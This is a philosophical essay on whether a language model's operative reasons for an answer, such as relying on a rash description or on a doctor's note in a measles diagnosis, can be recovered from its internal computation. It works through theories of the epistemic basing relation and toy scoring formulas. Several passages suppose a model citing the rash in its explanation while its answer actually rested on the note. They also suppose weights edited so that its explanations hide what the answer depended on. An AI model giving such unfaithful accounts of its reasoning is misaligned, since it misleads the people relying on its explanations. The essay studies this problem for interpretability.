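# Whether a Model's Reasons Can Be Inferred from Its Internal Computation Alone

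## What it means to ask for a model's reasons

People now ask large language models, which are programs that produce text, for judgments such as a diagnosis, a lending decision, or a verdict on a piece of code. A judgment normally rests on reasons, and one can ask a person or a model what they were. A model's developers can also record every number it computes on the way to an answer. Whether such a record would show the model's reasons is partly a question for mechanistic interpretability, the research field that explains a model's outputs by its internal mechanisms. It also depends on the older philosophical question of what it is to believe something for a reason.

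Suppose a hospital gives a model a prompt containing a description of a patient's rash, which fits measles, and a note from the referring doctor saying she thinks it is measles. The model answers that the patient has measles. It may have relied on the rash, the note, both, or neither, and the answer would be the same in each case. The difference matters to anyone who wants a second opinion, because a model that only repeats the doctor's view adds nothing to it and will be wrong whenever she is.

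Philosophers dispute whether a program can believe anything. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) suggests a way to set that dispute aside. He uses "generalized" attitudes to mean states that represent something as being so, or that aim at some outcome, whether or not the system has a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly qualifies, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. In this thin and provisional sense, a model can believe that the patient has measles and have reasons for believing it.

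### Three kinds of reason

Someone who asks for "the reason" behind the diagnosis could mean several things. One is a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or an action. The rash is a normative reason to believe that the patient has measles, and so is the note, since doctors are usually worth listening to. Both would count in favour of the diagnosis even if the model had ignored them.

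An explanatory reason is anything that explains why someone holds a belief. *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the philosophy of believing for reasons, gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion causes groundless beliefs to pop into her head. The lesion is an explanatory reason for these beliefs, but it isn't her reason for holding them, and she has none. A model could be in the same position. If an error in copying its files made it answer "measles" to every medical question, the error would explain the diagnosis, and neither the rash nor the note would have influenced it.

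An operative reason is a consideration on which a belief or decision is actually based. The survey takes the term from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and gives the example of Bobby, who thinks he will see an old friend again because a fortune cookie said so. This is his operative reason, even though it is terrible evidence. Operative reasons also need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which calls them "motivating" reasons, uses the case of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason to kill her, because she has been faithful. He is motivated by her supposed infidelity, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing.

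The hospital wants to know the model's operative reason, and it could simply ask the model. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends doing so. It argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that, if true, would make the answer make sense, rather than a trace of the mechanism that produced it, and that a language model can supply such reasons. This seems right for many purposes, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because the rash and the note would each make the diagnosis make sense. A model could copy the doctor's conclusion and then cite the rash, which is a good normative reason for the diagnosis but wasn't the model's operative reason.

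### Having a good reason and believing for it

Philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief call the link between a belief and its operative reasons the basing relation. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. This definition identifies the relation but doesn't explain what it consists in. On most theories, the reason must cause the belief in some appropriate way, and on some, the believer must also regard the reason as a good one.

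In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye uses two students to show why the basing relation matters. Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, so both have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A on the basis of that evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes it is true. Anna's belief seems better than Barry's, even though her evidence is no better.

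Philosophers usually describe the difference with two notions of justification. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, trace the distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978. On the standard picture they set out, a person has propositional justification for a claim if and only if she has sufficient reasons to believe it, whether or not she believes it. Her belief is doxastically justified if and only if she has those reasons and the belief is appropriately connected to them. Most epistemologists take this connection to be basing. Anna and Barry both have propositional justification, but only Anna's belief is doxastically justified.

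Anyone who reads the hospital's prompt can see that it contains evidence for measles. The model therefore has evidence available, as both students did, but it could still be more like Anna or more like Barry. Silva and Oliveira credit Thomas Kelly with the idea that the conditions under which people would keep believing something are a clue to their actual reasons for believing it. Barry, for instance, might well have expected his A even after a bad exam.

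Basing a belief on good evidence may not be enough to justify it. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case from John Turri in which two jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, conclude from the same good evidence that a defendant is guilty. Miss Improper thinks the evidence points to guilt because of what she reads in tea leaves, and only Miss Proper's belief seems justified. A model could likewise rely on the rash but connect it to measles by some absurd route, so finding its operative reason would not show that it reasoned well. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015) challenges the idea that a justified belief has to rest on an appropriate reason at all. Neither dispute changes the question of what the model based its measles diagnosis on, whether or not it reasoned well.

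*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the basing relation, which connects a belief or action to the reasons it rests on, to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack it. Its evidence is that models sometimes act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, and sometimes diagnose a problem correctly and then fail to fix it. The faulty explanations are good evidence that the action did not rest on the stated explanation, but much weaker evidence that it rested on no reason at all. A doctor who gives a muddled account of a correct diagnosis may still have based it on the patient's rash. To find out what the model's answer rested on, one would have to look at how the model produced it.

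### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A typical layer has two steps. In the attention step, the vector at one position takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at the end of the prompt can draw on the word "rash" a hundred words back. The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The layer adds the results to its input vectors and passes the sums to the next layer.

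After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one. This loop produces the word "measles". If the model writes a chain of thought (a series of intermediate steps) before the answer, those steps become part of the text from which it computes the answer.

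The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the vectors. Training sets them through many small adjustments, and in ordinary use they don't change between prompts. The activations are the numbers that the model computes on a particular input, including the vectors themselves. Chalmers compares this division to the distinction in philosophy of mind between standing beliefs and active judgments. A person has a standing belief, such as that Paris is the capital of France, even while asleep. In a network, standing beliefs would lie in the weights and active judgments in the activations. So the general link between measles and rashes would be in the weights, and the judgment that this patient has a rash would be in the activations, if it is anywhere.

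A model's internal computation consists of its weights, its activations on given inputs, and what its activations would be on other inputs, which anyone with the weights can find out by running the model. It does not include where the inputs or the weights came from. The tokens describing the rash are therefore included, but whether a patient actually had the rash is not, and neither is whether the training data contained thousands of clinical notes. Chalmers, by contrast, counts a network's history among the computational facts about it and also lets the interpreter use relevant facts about the environment. The narrower definition is needed here because the question is what can be inferred from the internals alone.

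An internal state is also different from what it is about. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes features as directions in the space of a model's internal vectors that connect the diverse manifestations of a single thing or property. A model might have one such direction for rashes, active whether the text says "rash", "spots" or "eruption". The direction is a pattern of numbers, but it is about a condition of somebody's skin. Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories of how a state comes to be about something. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, roughly what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The other is that its content depends on its use, meaning the later processing and behaviour that it drives. The first idea already requires facts from outside the model, since the weights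 and activations don't show what a state correlates with in the world.

Finding the right feature still wouldn't identify the reason. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, features for rash and measles could both be active whether the model represents that the patient has a rash, that she has none, or that the doctor asked about one. And even a model that accurately represents that the patient has a rash could have based its answer entirely on the note.

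### The determination claim and the recoverability claim

Two systems are internal duplicates if they are alike in internal computation, even if their surroundings or histories differ. The determination claim is that internal duplicates cannot differ in their operative reasons. Philosophers call this a supervenience claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the slogan for such claims as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Here, A-differences are differences in operative reasons and B-differences are differences in internal computation.

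If a technician copies the hospital's model to a second server and enters the same prompt, the determination claim implies that the copy relied on the rash if and only if the original did. Few people would object, but the two copies also share a training history. The claim becomes controversial when the duplicates have different training histories, for instance if training on texts from a world with different diseases had somehow produced the same weights.

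The determination claim has some initial plausibility. *Epistemic Reasons II* calls it hard to deny that people with the same mental states (leaving out states such as knowledge, which depend partly on what is true) have the same operative reasons. But the determination claim also needs the premise that systems with the same internal computation have the same beliefs. Philosophers have contested this premise at least since the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which internally identical people use the same word for different liquids.

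The determination claim has a weaker, well-known forerunner in Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in these respects. But his physical facts included Karl's history and the forces Karl exerts on his surroundings, and *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott's (2023) exposition of Lewis's theory, adds Karl's environment and evolutionary ancestry. Someone could therefore accept all of this and still reject the determination claim. Lewis also allowed that two interpretations of Karl might be equally correct, as long as both were available for both Karls. The determination claim can allow the same indeterminacy. Perhaps there is no fact of the matter about whether the model relied on the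 rash or the note, but then there must be none for its duplicates either.

The recoverability claim is that an investigator who knew only the internal computation could work out the operative reasons. She knows nothing else about this particular model or its surroundings, but she can use general knowledge, including whatever correct theory there is of how reasons relate to computation. Without such a theory, she could learn nothing from the numbers. Lewis imagined a similar investigator, a "mighty knower" who knows all the physical facts and works out from them everything about Karl's mind. He meant this only to dramatize the question of which facts determine which, and he dismissed the limits on a real investigator's endurance, intelligence and memory as irrelevant to that question. Those limits matter a great deal to whether a hospital could find out why its model said "measles".

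The recoverability claim can't be true unless the determination claim is. If two internal duplicates had different operative reasons, the investigator would have the same information about both and couldn't tell which reasons belonged to which. But the determination claim could be true even if the recoverability claim were false. A large number determines its prime factors, even though existing computers may be unable to find them. Similarly, a model's internals could determine that it relied on the note even if nobody could ever trace this through billions of weights.

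It is unclear how serious that obstacle is. Chalmers is fairly optimistic, because researchers can know almost everything about the algorithm an AI system runs, and nobody knows that much about a brain. He wants an interpretability tool to do what he calls "reason logging", which would show a link between two attitudes whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming the later one. But he concedes that no general method can answer every question about what a program will do (whether it will ever halt, for example), and that nobody yet has anything close to a complete theory of what gives internal states their content. An investigator who could see every weight and activation would still need such a theory to say which of them amounted to relying on the rash.

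The determination claim could also be false without mattering much in practice. A banknote's paper and ink don't determine whether it is genuine, since a perfect forgery would have the same ones, but anyone who knows where it was printed can tell. Lewis accepted something like this for ordinary reports of belief. On Elliott's account, he held that such reports can assign different contents to psychological duplicates in the narrow sense, because the contents depend partly on the things around them. If a model's reasons work the same way, its weights and activations alone don't settle whether it relied on the rash, but a developer who also has the training records and knows where the prompt came from might easily work it out. She might not even notice that she was using the extra information, since she would take it for granted that the model had learned about human diseases from human texts.

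## When a cause of a belief is also its reason

On most theories of the basing relation, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief. The best-known argument for this requirement comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, which is about actions rather than beliefs.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson observed that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a woman leaves a party early. She is tired, and a man she dislikes has just arrived. She is aware of both, and either would make sense of her leaving, but she may have left only because she was tired. Davidson argued that in that case her tiredness caused her to leave and her dislike of the man didn't. Many philosophers at the time thought that giving a person's reason meant showing what made the action sensible to her. That doesn't distinguish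 the reason she acted on from the other one, since both made leaving sensible to her. Davidson thought that anyone who rejects his causal account needs to explain the difference another way.

Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, gives a corresponding argument for belief. He imagines a master butcher who can judge the weight of a slab of meat by eye as reliably as a digital scale. The butcher sees a scale display 25 pounds for a slab, and also judges by eye that it weighs about 25 pounds. He forms his belief for only one of these reasons. Turri thinks that something must explain why it was that one, because the link between a reason and a belief can't be a brute fact. He also thinks that reasons make a difference to beliefs. If we learned that a witness's testimony had no effect on whether, or how strongly, a juror believed the defendant guilty, we would conclude that the testimony wasn't the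 juror's reason. Causation would explain both points, since causes make a difference to their effects. Turri argues that no rival theory proposed so far explains both, including Marshall Swain's theory that a reason need not have caused the belief, as long as it would have done so in other circumstances.

The argument has two weaknesses. Turri admits he doesn't know how to argue that the link isn't brute, and a better rival could still emerge. But it is hard to see how the rash could be the model's reason if the model would have computed the same numbers without it.

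A causal theory of reasons has to explain how the patient's rash, which is outside the model, could be a cause of its answer. It also has to cover operative reasons that are false, like Desdemona's infidelity, where there is no fact to cause the belief. *Epistemic Reasons II* points out that a causal theory can allow for both cases, because the state that represents a reason can cause the belief even if the reason itself is only a proposition. The question for the model is then whether an internal state representing the rash helped cause the answer. A complete record of the internal computation would include every such cause and effect, so Davidson's argument seems at first to favour the determination claim.

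### Deviant causal chains

But a consideration can cause a belief without being a reason for it. In the standard example, from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia and believes that he sees her. The belief rattles him, so he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his reason for thinking that his leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson described one for action in 1973, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he lets go.

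Something similar can happen to a language model. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window, and some chat software deletes the oldest text when a conversation exceeds that limit. Suppose the hospital's prompt begins with an instruction to answer "undetermined" unless a laboratory has confirmed the diagnosis. The doctor then adds a long description of the rash, which makes the prompt too long. The software deletes the instruction, and the model answers "measles" based on the doctor's note. The description changed the answer only through its length, so unrelated text of the same length would have had the same effect.

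In this example the odd step takes place in the software around the model, so the network's computation begins with the shortened prompt. An investigator could run the model again with the soup recipe in place of the description. If neither the answer nor its probability changed, she would know that the rash wasn't an operative reason. She wouldn't learn from the internals why the instruction was missing, but she wouldn't need to. Deviant chains are harder to exclude when the odd step lies inside the network. She then needs a principle that separates them from ordinary reasoning, and philosophers have proposed several.

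### Causes that keep a belief in place

Paul Moser's 1989 theory requires the reason to causally sustain the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a reason to a rope that holds up a hanging plant. Moser also requires the person to associate the reason with the belief, and this association must help sustain the belief too. She associates them if she has ever been directly aware of the reason as supporting the belief, and this awareness has left her disposed to think of the reason when she attends to her evidence.

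Some philosophers think that what first caused a belief can still be a reason for it, even if it no longer sustains the belief. Most people can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, and perhaps their belief still rests on whatever first taught them. Suppose a model answers "measles" because of a rash described in the conversation, and the description later drops out while the answer stays in. When the hospital asks again, the model repeats "measles" because its earlier answer is still in the text. If only the causes that now sustain a belief count as reasons, the model's reason is now its earlier answer, and the computation for the second reply contains everything relevant. If original causes count as well, its reason may still be the rash, but that computation doesn't show where the earlier answer came from, since a nurse could have typed the same words.

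Moser's association requirement excludes the Sylvia case, since the man was never aware of her presence as evidence that his leg hurt. It doesn't exclude an example of Ye's, in which someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the conclusion that he is perspiring. These thoughts excite him, the excitement makes him perspire, and he then believes that he is perspiring. The reason and the association both caused the belief, but in the wrong way. Moser can exclude this case only because his definition also requires the sustaining to be "nondeviant". McCain (2011) complains in *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation* that such a clause merely acknowledges the problem.

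The association requirement may also be too demanding. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, imagines a bar whose patrons come to believe that it sells hot pretzels because it shows them subliminal messages saying so. Their belief could be based on the messages even though they were never aware of them. An investigator could learn from a model's internal computation which states sustained its answer. To apply the rest of Moser's definition, she would also need to know what counts as direct awareness in a network, and to recognise a deviant chain without being told what one is.

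### Direct causes

McCain tries to exclude deviant chains with James Woodward's theory of causation, which defines causes through interventions. An intervention changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Two kinds of cause matter for McCain.

A variable is a direct cause of an outcome if some intervention on it would change the outcome while every other variable is held fixed at some value. It is an actual cause if its having the value it did made a difference in the case at hand. To test for this, we can set variables off the path from it to the outcome to other values, as long as those values would have left the outcome unchanged. McCain illustrates the difference with a fire. An arsonist plants an incendiary device, which fails, but a short circuit makes a spark that starts a fire. The short circuit is an actual cause, because there would have been no fire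 without it. It isn't a direct cause, because changing it does nothing once the spark is held fixed. The device is a direct cause, because it would have made the difference if there had been no spark, but it isn't an actual cause, because it failed.

On McCain's theory, someone's belief rests on her reasons if and only if three conditions hold:

- **Directness:** each of the reasons is a direct cause of the belief.
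- **Actuality:** each of them is an actual cause of it.
- **Sufficiency:** if all the other direct causes were set to zero and the reasons stayed as they are, she would still have the belief.

McCain includes sufficiency because he wants to know when good reasons justify a belief. For basing in general, which covers bad reasons too, he requires only directness and actuality.

The man's belief that he sees Sylvia fails the directness test, because changing whether he has it doesn't affect his belief that his leg hurts as long as the leg stays scalded. Likewise, in the context window example, swapping the rash for a soup recipe has no effect if the instruction stays missing. McCain also considers Sally, whose good reasons for a belief make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and this thought then causes the belief. Her reasons also fail the test, because they cause the belief only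 through that thought.

A drawback of the directness requirement is that reasons don't pass down a chain of inferences. If Sally infers one thing from her evidence and a second thing from that, her second conclusion isn't based on the evidence. McCain replies that the conclusion still depends on the evidence for its justification, because each link must be justified in turn. If a model writes "the rash fits measles" in its chain of thought and answers from that sentence alone, the sentence would be its reason for the answer, and the rash would be its reason for the sentence.

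Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, argues that requiring a direct cause has much worse consequences. Evidence normally produces a belief by making something seem true to a person who is disposed to believe what seems true to her. If the seeming and the disposition stay fixed, changing the evidence doesn't change the belief, so evidence is never a direct cause and, under this requirement, no belief is based on it. The problem is starker in a transformer, because each layer receives only the vectors that the previous layer passed on. If all the vectors after any layer stay fixed, nothing earlier can affect the answer, so neither the rash nor the note would be a direct cause of anything the model says.

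The obvious reply is to leave the intermediate steps out of the list of variables. McCain says that the list should consist mostly of mental states such as beliefs, perceptions and desires, and, following Woodward, that it depends on the purpose of the inquiry. The weights and activations don't specify such a list, so an investigator couldn't find it by examining them more closely. This isn't yet a problem for the determination claim, since she would get the same result for two internal duplicates if she used the same list for both.

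### The measles diagnosis in numbers

A simplified version of the diagnosis shows what McCain's conditions can and can't settle. Suppose the model computes only a score, 2R + 3N − b. R is 1 if the prompt describes the rash and 0 if it doesn't. N is defined the same way for the doctor's note, and b is a fixed number that sets how much evidence the model needs. The model believes that the patient has measles when the score exceeds 0. In the actual case, R and N are both 1.

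| What the prompt contains | Score if b = 1.5 | Score if b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rash and note | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Note only | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rash only | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither | −1.5 | −2.5 |

With b at 1.5, either the rash or the note would be enough on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, which would stand on either the four or the one. Removing both cues makes the belief disappear, but an investigator who removed one at a time would see no change in what the model believed, and might wrongly conclude that it had relied on neither.

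McCain's conditions avoid this mistake. With the note absent, the score is 0.5 with the rash and −1.5 without it, so the rash is a direct cause. It is also an actual cause, because removing the note while the rash stays doesn't change the belief, so the test permits the note's absence. The rash is sufficient, since it gives 0.5 by itself. The note also meets all three conditions, with scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The model's belief is therefore based on both, which seems right. McCain gives the same verdict on a person who has good reasons for a belief and would also have held it from wishful thinking.

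When b is 2.5, the verdict depends on a choice that the theory leaves open. Suppose each cue is either present or absent, and the model either believes or doesn't. The model then believes exactly when the note is present. Changing the rash never changes the belief, so the rash isn't a direct cause, and the belief rests on the note alone.

McCain uses yes-or-no values for simplicity, but he allows finer ones. Suppose N can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on how confident the doctor sounds. At N = 0.5 the score is 1 with the rash and −1 without it, so the rash is a direct cause. It is also an actual cause, because the belief would survive if the note were weakened to 0.5 and the rash stayed. The rash isn't sufficient alone, since it gives only −0.5, but the rash and the note together satisfy all three conditions. The result is the same if belief comes in degrees and the score measures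 its strength, because the rash raises the score from 0.5 to 2.5. The result would also change if the sufficiency test treated b as a cause and set it to zero, because the rash alone would then score 2 and pass.

The finer description seems better for a language model, which computes probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. Turri's argument also favors it, since he counts a change in how strongly someone believes something as making a difference, although he says he has no clear intuitions about overdetermination. A hospital would presumably want to know that the rash had made the model more confident. But the model's weights are the same under either description. The internal computation supplies every score in the table, and the disagreement is about what counts as relying on something.

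Flowerree raises a different worry about McCain's conditions, that a bias can affect how someone reads his evidence without being one of his premises. Chet, an employer, judges that an applicant called Trayvon has a poor file. The file is poor, but Chet would have read it more favorably under a name that sounded white. Flowerree thinks Chet's belief satisfies all three conditions and still isn't justified. In the diagnosis, a bias of this kind might change the 2 in front of R for some patients and not for others. Such a bias would at least be easier to discover in a model than in Chet, because an investigator could run the model on the same file under different names.

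### Habits and glitches

The odd steps so far have all involved something besides the workings of a brain or a network, such as spilled tea or a thought about butterflies. Turri describes a case in which the odd step involves only the workings of a brain. Through a random malfunction in his brain, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted causes him to believe that the Patriots, an American football team, will win twelve games this season. No other mental state comes between the two beliefs, so the belief about the lettuce passes the tests of directness and actuality, but it doesn't seem to be Wilt's reason for his belief about the Patriots.

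McCain discusses a similar case in which Sally's good reasons produce her belief through a deviant neural pathway. He accepts that her belief is based on those reasons, because he thinks it doesn't matter if the physical states underlying her beliefs behave strangely. This verdict is easier to accept for Sally, whose reasons support her conclusion, than for Wilt.

Turri's own solution relies on the difference between an outcome that manifests a disposition and one that merely happens because of it. When a glass falls and shatters, the shattering manifests its fragility. If someone catches a falling carafe because she knows that glass is fragile, the carafe stays whole because of its fragility, but this outcome doesn't manifest that fragility. Turri proposes that a person believes something for a given reason if and only if the reason's causing the belief manifests at least one of her cognitive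 traits. A cognitive trait is a disposition or habit of forming beliefs in certain circumstances, such as trusting what people say or reasoning in a familiar pattern. The man with the tea has a habit of believing that he is in pain when he is, and that habit produces one link in the causal chain. But he has no habit of moving from beliefs about Sylvia to the belief that he is in pain, so the causal relation between the two beliefs doesn't manifest a trait.

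Ye argues that habits can themselves be deviant, using the example of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class and always notices when he is running. Joe is therefore regularly disposed to believe he is running whenever he believes he is late, but his lateness isn't his evidence that he is running. *Epistemic Reasons II* adds the case of someone whose flawed character leads her from one thought to another even though she thinks they are unconnected. The first thought doesn't seem to be her reason for the second.

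A model's internal computation includes how it would respond to other inputs, so it includes the dispositions Turri needs. It is less clear whether the computation also shows which dispositions are traits and which are glitches. One can try to separate them by frequency, since Wilt's malfunction was a random quirk, unlike a habit. This is easy to check in a network. If a memory error changed a number during a single run, the recorded activations would not match what the weights produce on the same input, and running the model again would reveal the glitch.

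A corrupted weight is different because its effect can last. Suppose a copying error permanently linked wilted lettuce to a Patriots win in the model. The link would work every time, so it would be a cognitive trait by Turri's definition. He could accept this, since he grants that a man disposed to trust some strange connection would plausibly hold his belief on the basis of it. If he does, his theory needs no notion of proper function and internal duplicates have the same traits, but a malfunction can become a way of reasoning if the damage lasts.

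Calling the corrupted link a glitch, even if it operates regularly, requires saying what the network is supposed to do. Turri comes close to this when he extends his theory to machines, because he relies on the features that enable a system to produce its results in a "normal environment", and "normal" already suggests a standard. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, adopts such a standard explicitly. He argues that cases of neurological breakdown are counterexamples to both McCain's theory and Turri's, and that believing for a reason means exercising a capacity whose function is to be sensitive to normative reasons. Unlike a disposition, which is only a tendency to behave in a certain way, a capacity in his sense has an aim, so its exercise can go wrong.

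This choice matters for the determination claim. Two models could be internal duplicates even though one got its lettuce link from training and the other from a copying error that produced the same weight. If a link's history decides whether it is functioning properly, the lettuce could be an operative reason in one model and not in the other, which would be impossible if a stable disposition were enough. The hospital needs the stable disposition to predict the model's answers, so there is a practical case for requiring nothing more. That doesn't make it the correct theory of reasons, and many people would resist saying that Wilt could acquire reasons by having his malfunction often enough.

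### Believing that the evidence supports the conclusion

Ye thinks that what matters is why the reason leads to the belief at all, and that all these repairs mistakenly rely on some special feature of the path from one to the other, such as its being direct or habitual. On the theory Ye calls "causation caused by believing", a belief rests on a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Joe's lateness causes him to believe that he is running, but not because he thinks that lateness is evidence of running.

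Ye uses the example of a computer to explain how something can cause a causal relation. Pressing a mouse button triggers the cursor to move. The engineers who built the computer also helped cause the movement, by setting it up so that pressing the button would have this effect. In the same way, a belief that rashes are evidence of measles could cause a description of a rash to trigger the diagnosis.

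In the scoring example, let T be 1 if the model has a state representing rashes as evidence of measles, and 0 otherwise. If the score is 2TR + 3N − b, the rash has an effect only when T is 1, which is the pattern Ye requires. If the score is 2R + T + 3N − b, the rash and the state both raise the score, but the rash would have the same effect without the state. Ye rejects this second pattern as an account of basing because it allows cases like the man who perspires from excitement. An investigator could tell the two patterns apart by setting T to 0 and checking whether the rash still affected the score.

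The harder question is whether a model has any such state. In the original formula, 2R + 3N − b, nothing corresponds to T. If the model's belief in the connection were just the 2 in front of R, it couldn't cause the rash to have its effect, because it would only be the fact that the rash has that effect. Ye also holds that the belief is more than a disposition to draw the conclusion from the evidence. On this theory, a model that worked exactly as the formula describes would have no operative reasons, even though the rash reliably moved its answer. Training set the 2 to its present value, and training isn't part of the internal computation.

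Critics make a related complaint that the theory asks too much of children, who believe many things for good reasons without having views about evidence. Ye replies that the belief can be implicit, and that something like "if R, then p" may be enough. If the standard is that low, a language model might well meet it. An investigator could tell from the internal computation whether the rash's effect depended on some further state, but would again need a theory of content to tell whether that state was a belief about evidence.

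### Crossed wires

In *The Debasing Demon* (2010), Jonathan Schaffer imagines an evil demon that interferes with the basing relation. Descartes's demon makes the world different from how it appears, whereas Schaffer's can leave a person with true beliefs and good evidence for them. It makes her hold those beliefs on a bad basis, such as a wish, while it seems to her that she holds them on the evidence, so she is in Barry's position but thinks she is in Anna's.

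Patrick Bondy and J. Adam Carter replied in 2018 that such a demon is impossible on any plausible theory of basing. Deviant causal chains suggest one way to defend this conclusion. If the demon has to interfere with someone's mind to make a wish produce a belief, then the wish causes the belief in much the way that Sylvia caused the man to think his leg hurt, and the belief isn't based on the wish. This defense helps only a little, because the belief wouldn't be based on the evidence either.

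Someone could do what the demon does by editing the weights of the hospital's model so that its diagnosis depended only on the note, while its written explanations still cited the rash. In the scoring example, this means changing the 2 in front of R to 0. The model would still answer "measles" for this patient, with b at either 1.5 or 2.5, and nothing it wrote would reveal the change. But the change would be visible in the weights, and deleting the rash from the prompt would no longer lower the score. Any tampering that changes what the answer depends on has to change the internal computation, so a complete record of that computation would include it.

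The record would not show that anyone had tampered with the model, because ordinary training could have produced one with the same coefficient of 0 on R and identical internals. An investigator could establish from either model that it ignores the rash. If it also matters whether the link from the note to the diagnosis is proper reasoning or a malfunction, she would have to find out how the weights were produced.

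## Theories on which causation is not enough, or not needed

If the rash has no effect on the model's answer, then on every causal theory it isn't one of the model's reasons. In 1971 Keith Lehrer described a man who, he thought, could know something through evidence that has no effect on his belief. A lawyer defends a client accused of eight grisly murders. All the evidence suggests that the client committed seven of them, and everyone believes he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes his client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that he recognises as a proof of the client's innocence of that murder. But the murders were so horrible that he badly wants to believe the killer of all eight victims is no longer at large, and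 only the cards, not the proof, can overcome this desire.

Lehrer thought the proof could give the lawyer knowledge. If knowledge requires a belief that rests on a good reason, his belief must rest on the proof, even though the proof didn't cause it. Alvin Goldman replied in 1979 that if the lawyer's belief depends only on the cards, it seems "intuitively wrong" to say that he knows. Bondy and Carter write in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference* that the case has divided epistemologists ever since.

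Goldman's verdict seems better, at least about basing. If the cards had indicated guilt, the lawyer would have believed his client guilty despite having the proof. The proof gives him propositional justification, and he could present it in court, which may be why his position looks better than that of someone who has only the cards. A model could likewise recognise that the rash establishes measles and still take its answer from the doctor's note.

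### Causes that were never needed

Marshall Swain agreed with Lehrer about the lawyer but wanted to keep some link between reasons and causes. He called the proof a "pseudo-overdeterminant" of the belief, meaning that it didn't cause the belief but would have caused it if the actual causes had been absent but the reason and the belief had both still been present. So we imagine the lawyer without his belief about the cards, but still with the proof and still believing that his client is innocent. He can't have had the strong desire in that situation, because it would have prevented him from believing in his client's innocence, so nothing stops the proof from causing the belief.

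Swain's test gives an odd result in the scoring example. Suppose the hospital's prompt includes an instruction to disregard written descriptions of symptoms. Let D be 1 if the instruction is present and 0 if it isn't, and let the score be 2R(1 − D) + 3N − b, with b at 1.5. With the rash, the note and the instruction all present, the rash contributes nothing and the score is 1.5. Without the note, the score would be −1.5 and the model wouldn't believe that the patient has measles. But Swain's test has us suppose that the note is missing and the model believes it anyway. In that case the instruction would presumably have been missing too, the score would have been 0.5, and the rash would have caused the belief. The test therefore seems to count the rash as an operative reason even though the model successfully ignored it.

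The result also depends on which change we imagine. If we kept the instruction and lowered b to −1, the score without the note would be 1, and the rash would still have no effect. Swain permits only the minimum necessary changes, but the weights don't determine whether removing an instruction is a smaller change than lowering a threshold.

In Joseph Tolliver's 1982 counterexample, a physics student knows how to calculate a pendulum's period (the time it takes to complete a swing) from its length, and its length from its period. She measures the length and calculates the period, so her belief about the period rests on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But Tolliver claims that if she had held both beliefs without measuring the length, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory then implies that each belief rests on the other.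 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Swain could stipulate that the student doesn't infer the length from the period in the imagined situation, which again requires a rule about which changes to allow.

### Taking something to be a good reason

Tolliver's own theory doesn't require the reason to cause the belief. To base a belief on a reason, someone must accept both and believe that the reason is evidence for the belief. To settle which belief is based on which, the theory also requires that, if they were now accepting the reason for the first time, they would become more confident that the belief is at least as likely to be true as they currently think. The student's belief about the length passes this test as a reason for her belief about the period, but not the other way round, because she needed the length to work out the period. On this theory, the lawyer's belief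 is based on the proof, as Lehrer wanted.

Philosophers call these theories doxastic because they make basing depend on what a person believes about her reasons. Ye also requires such a belief, but only to make the reason take effect, whereas a doxastic theory doesn't require the reason to have any effect.

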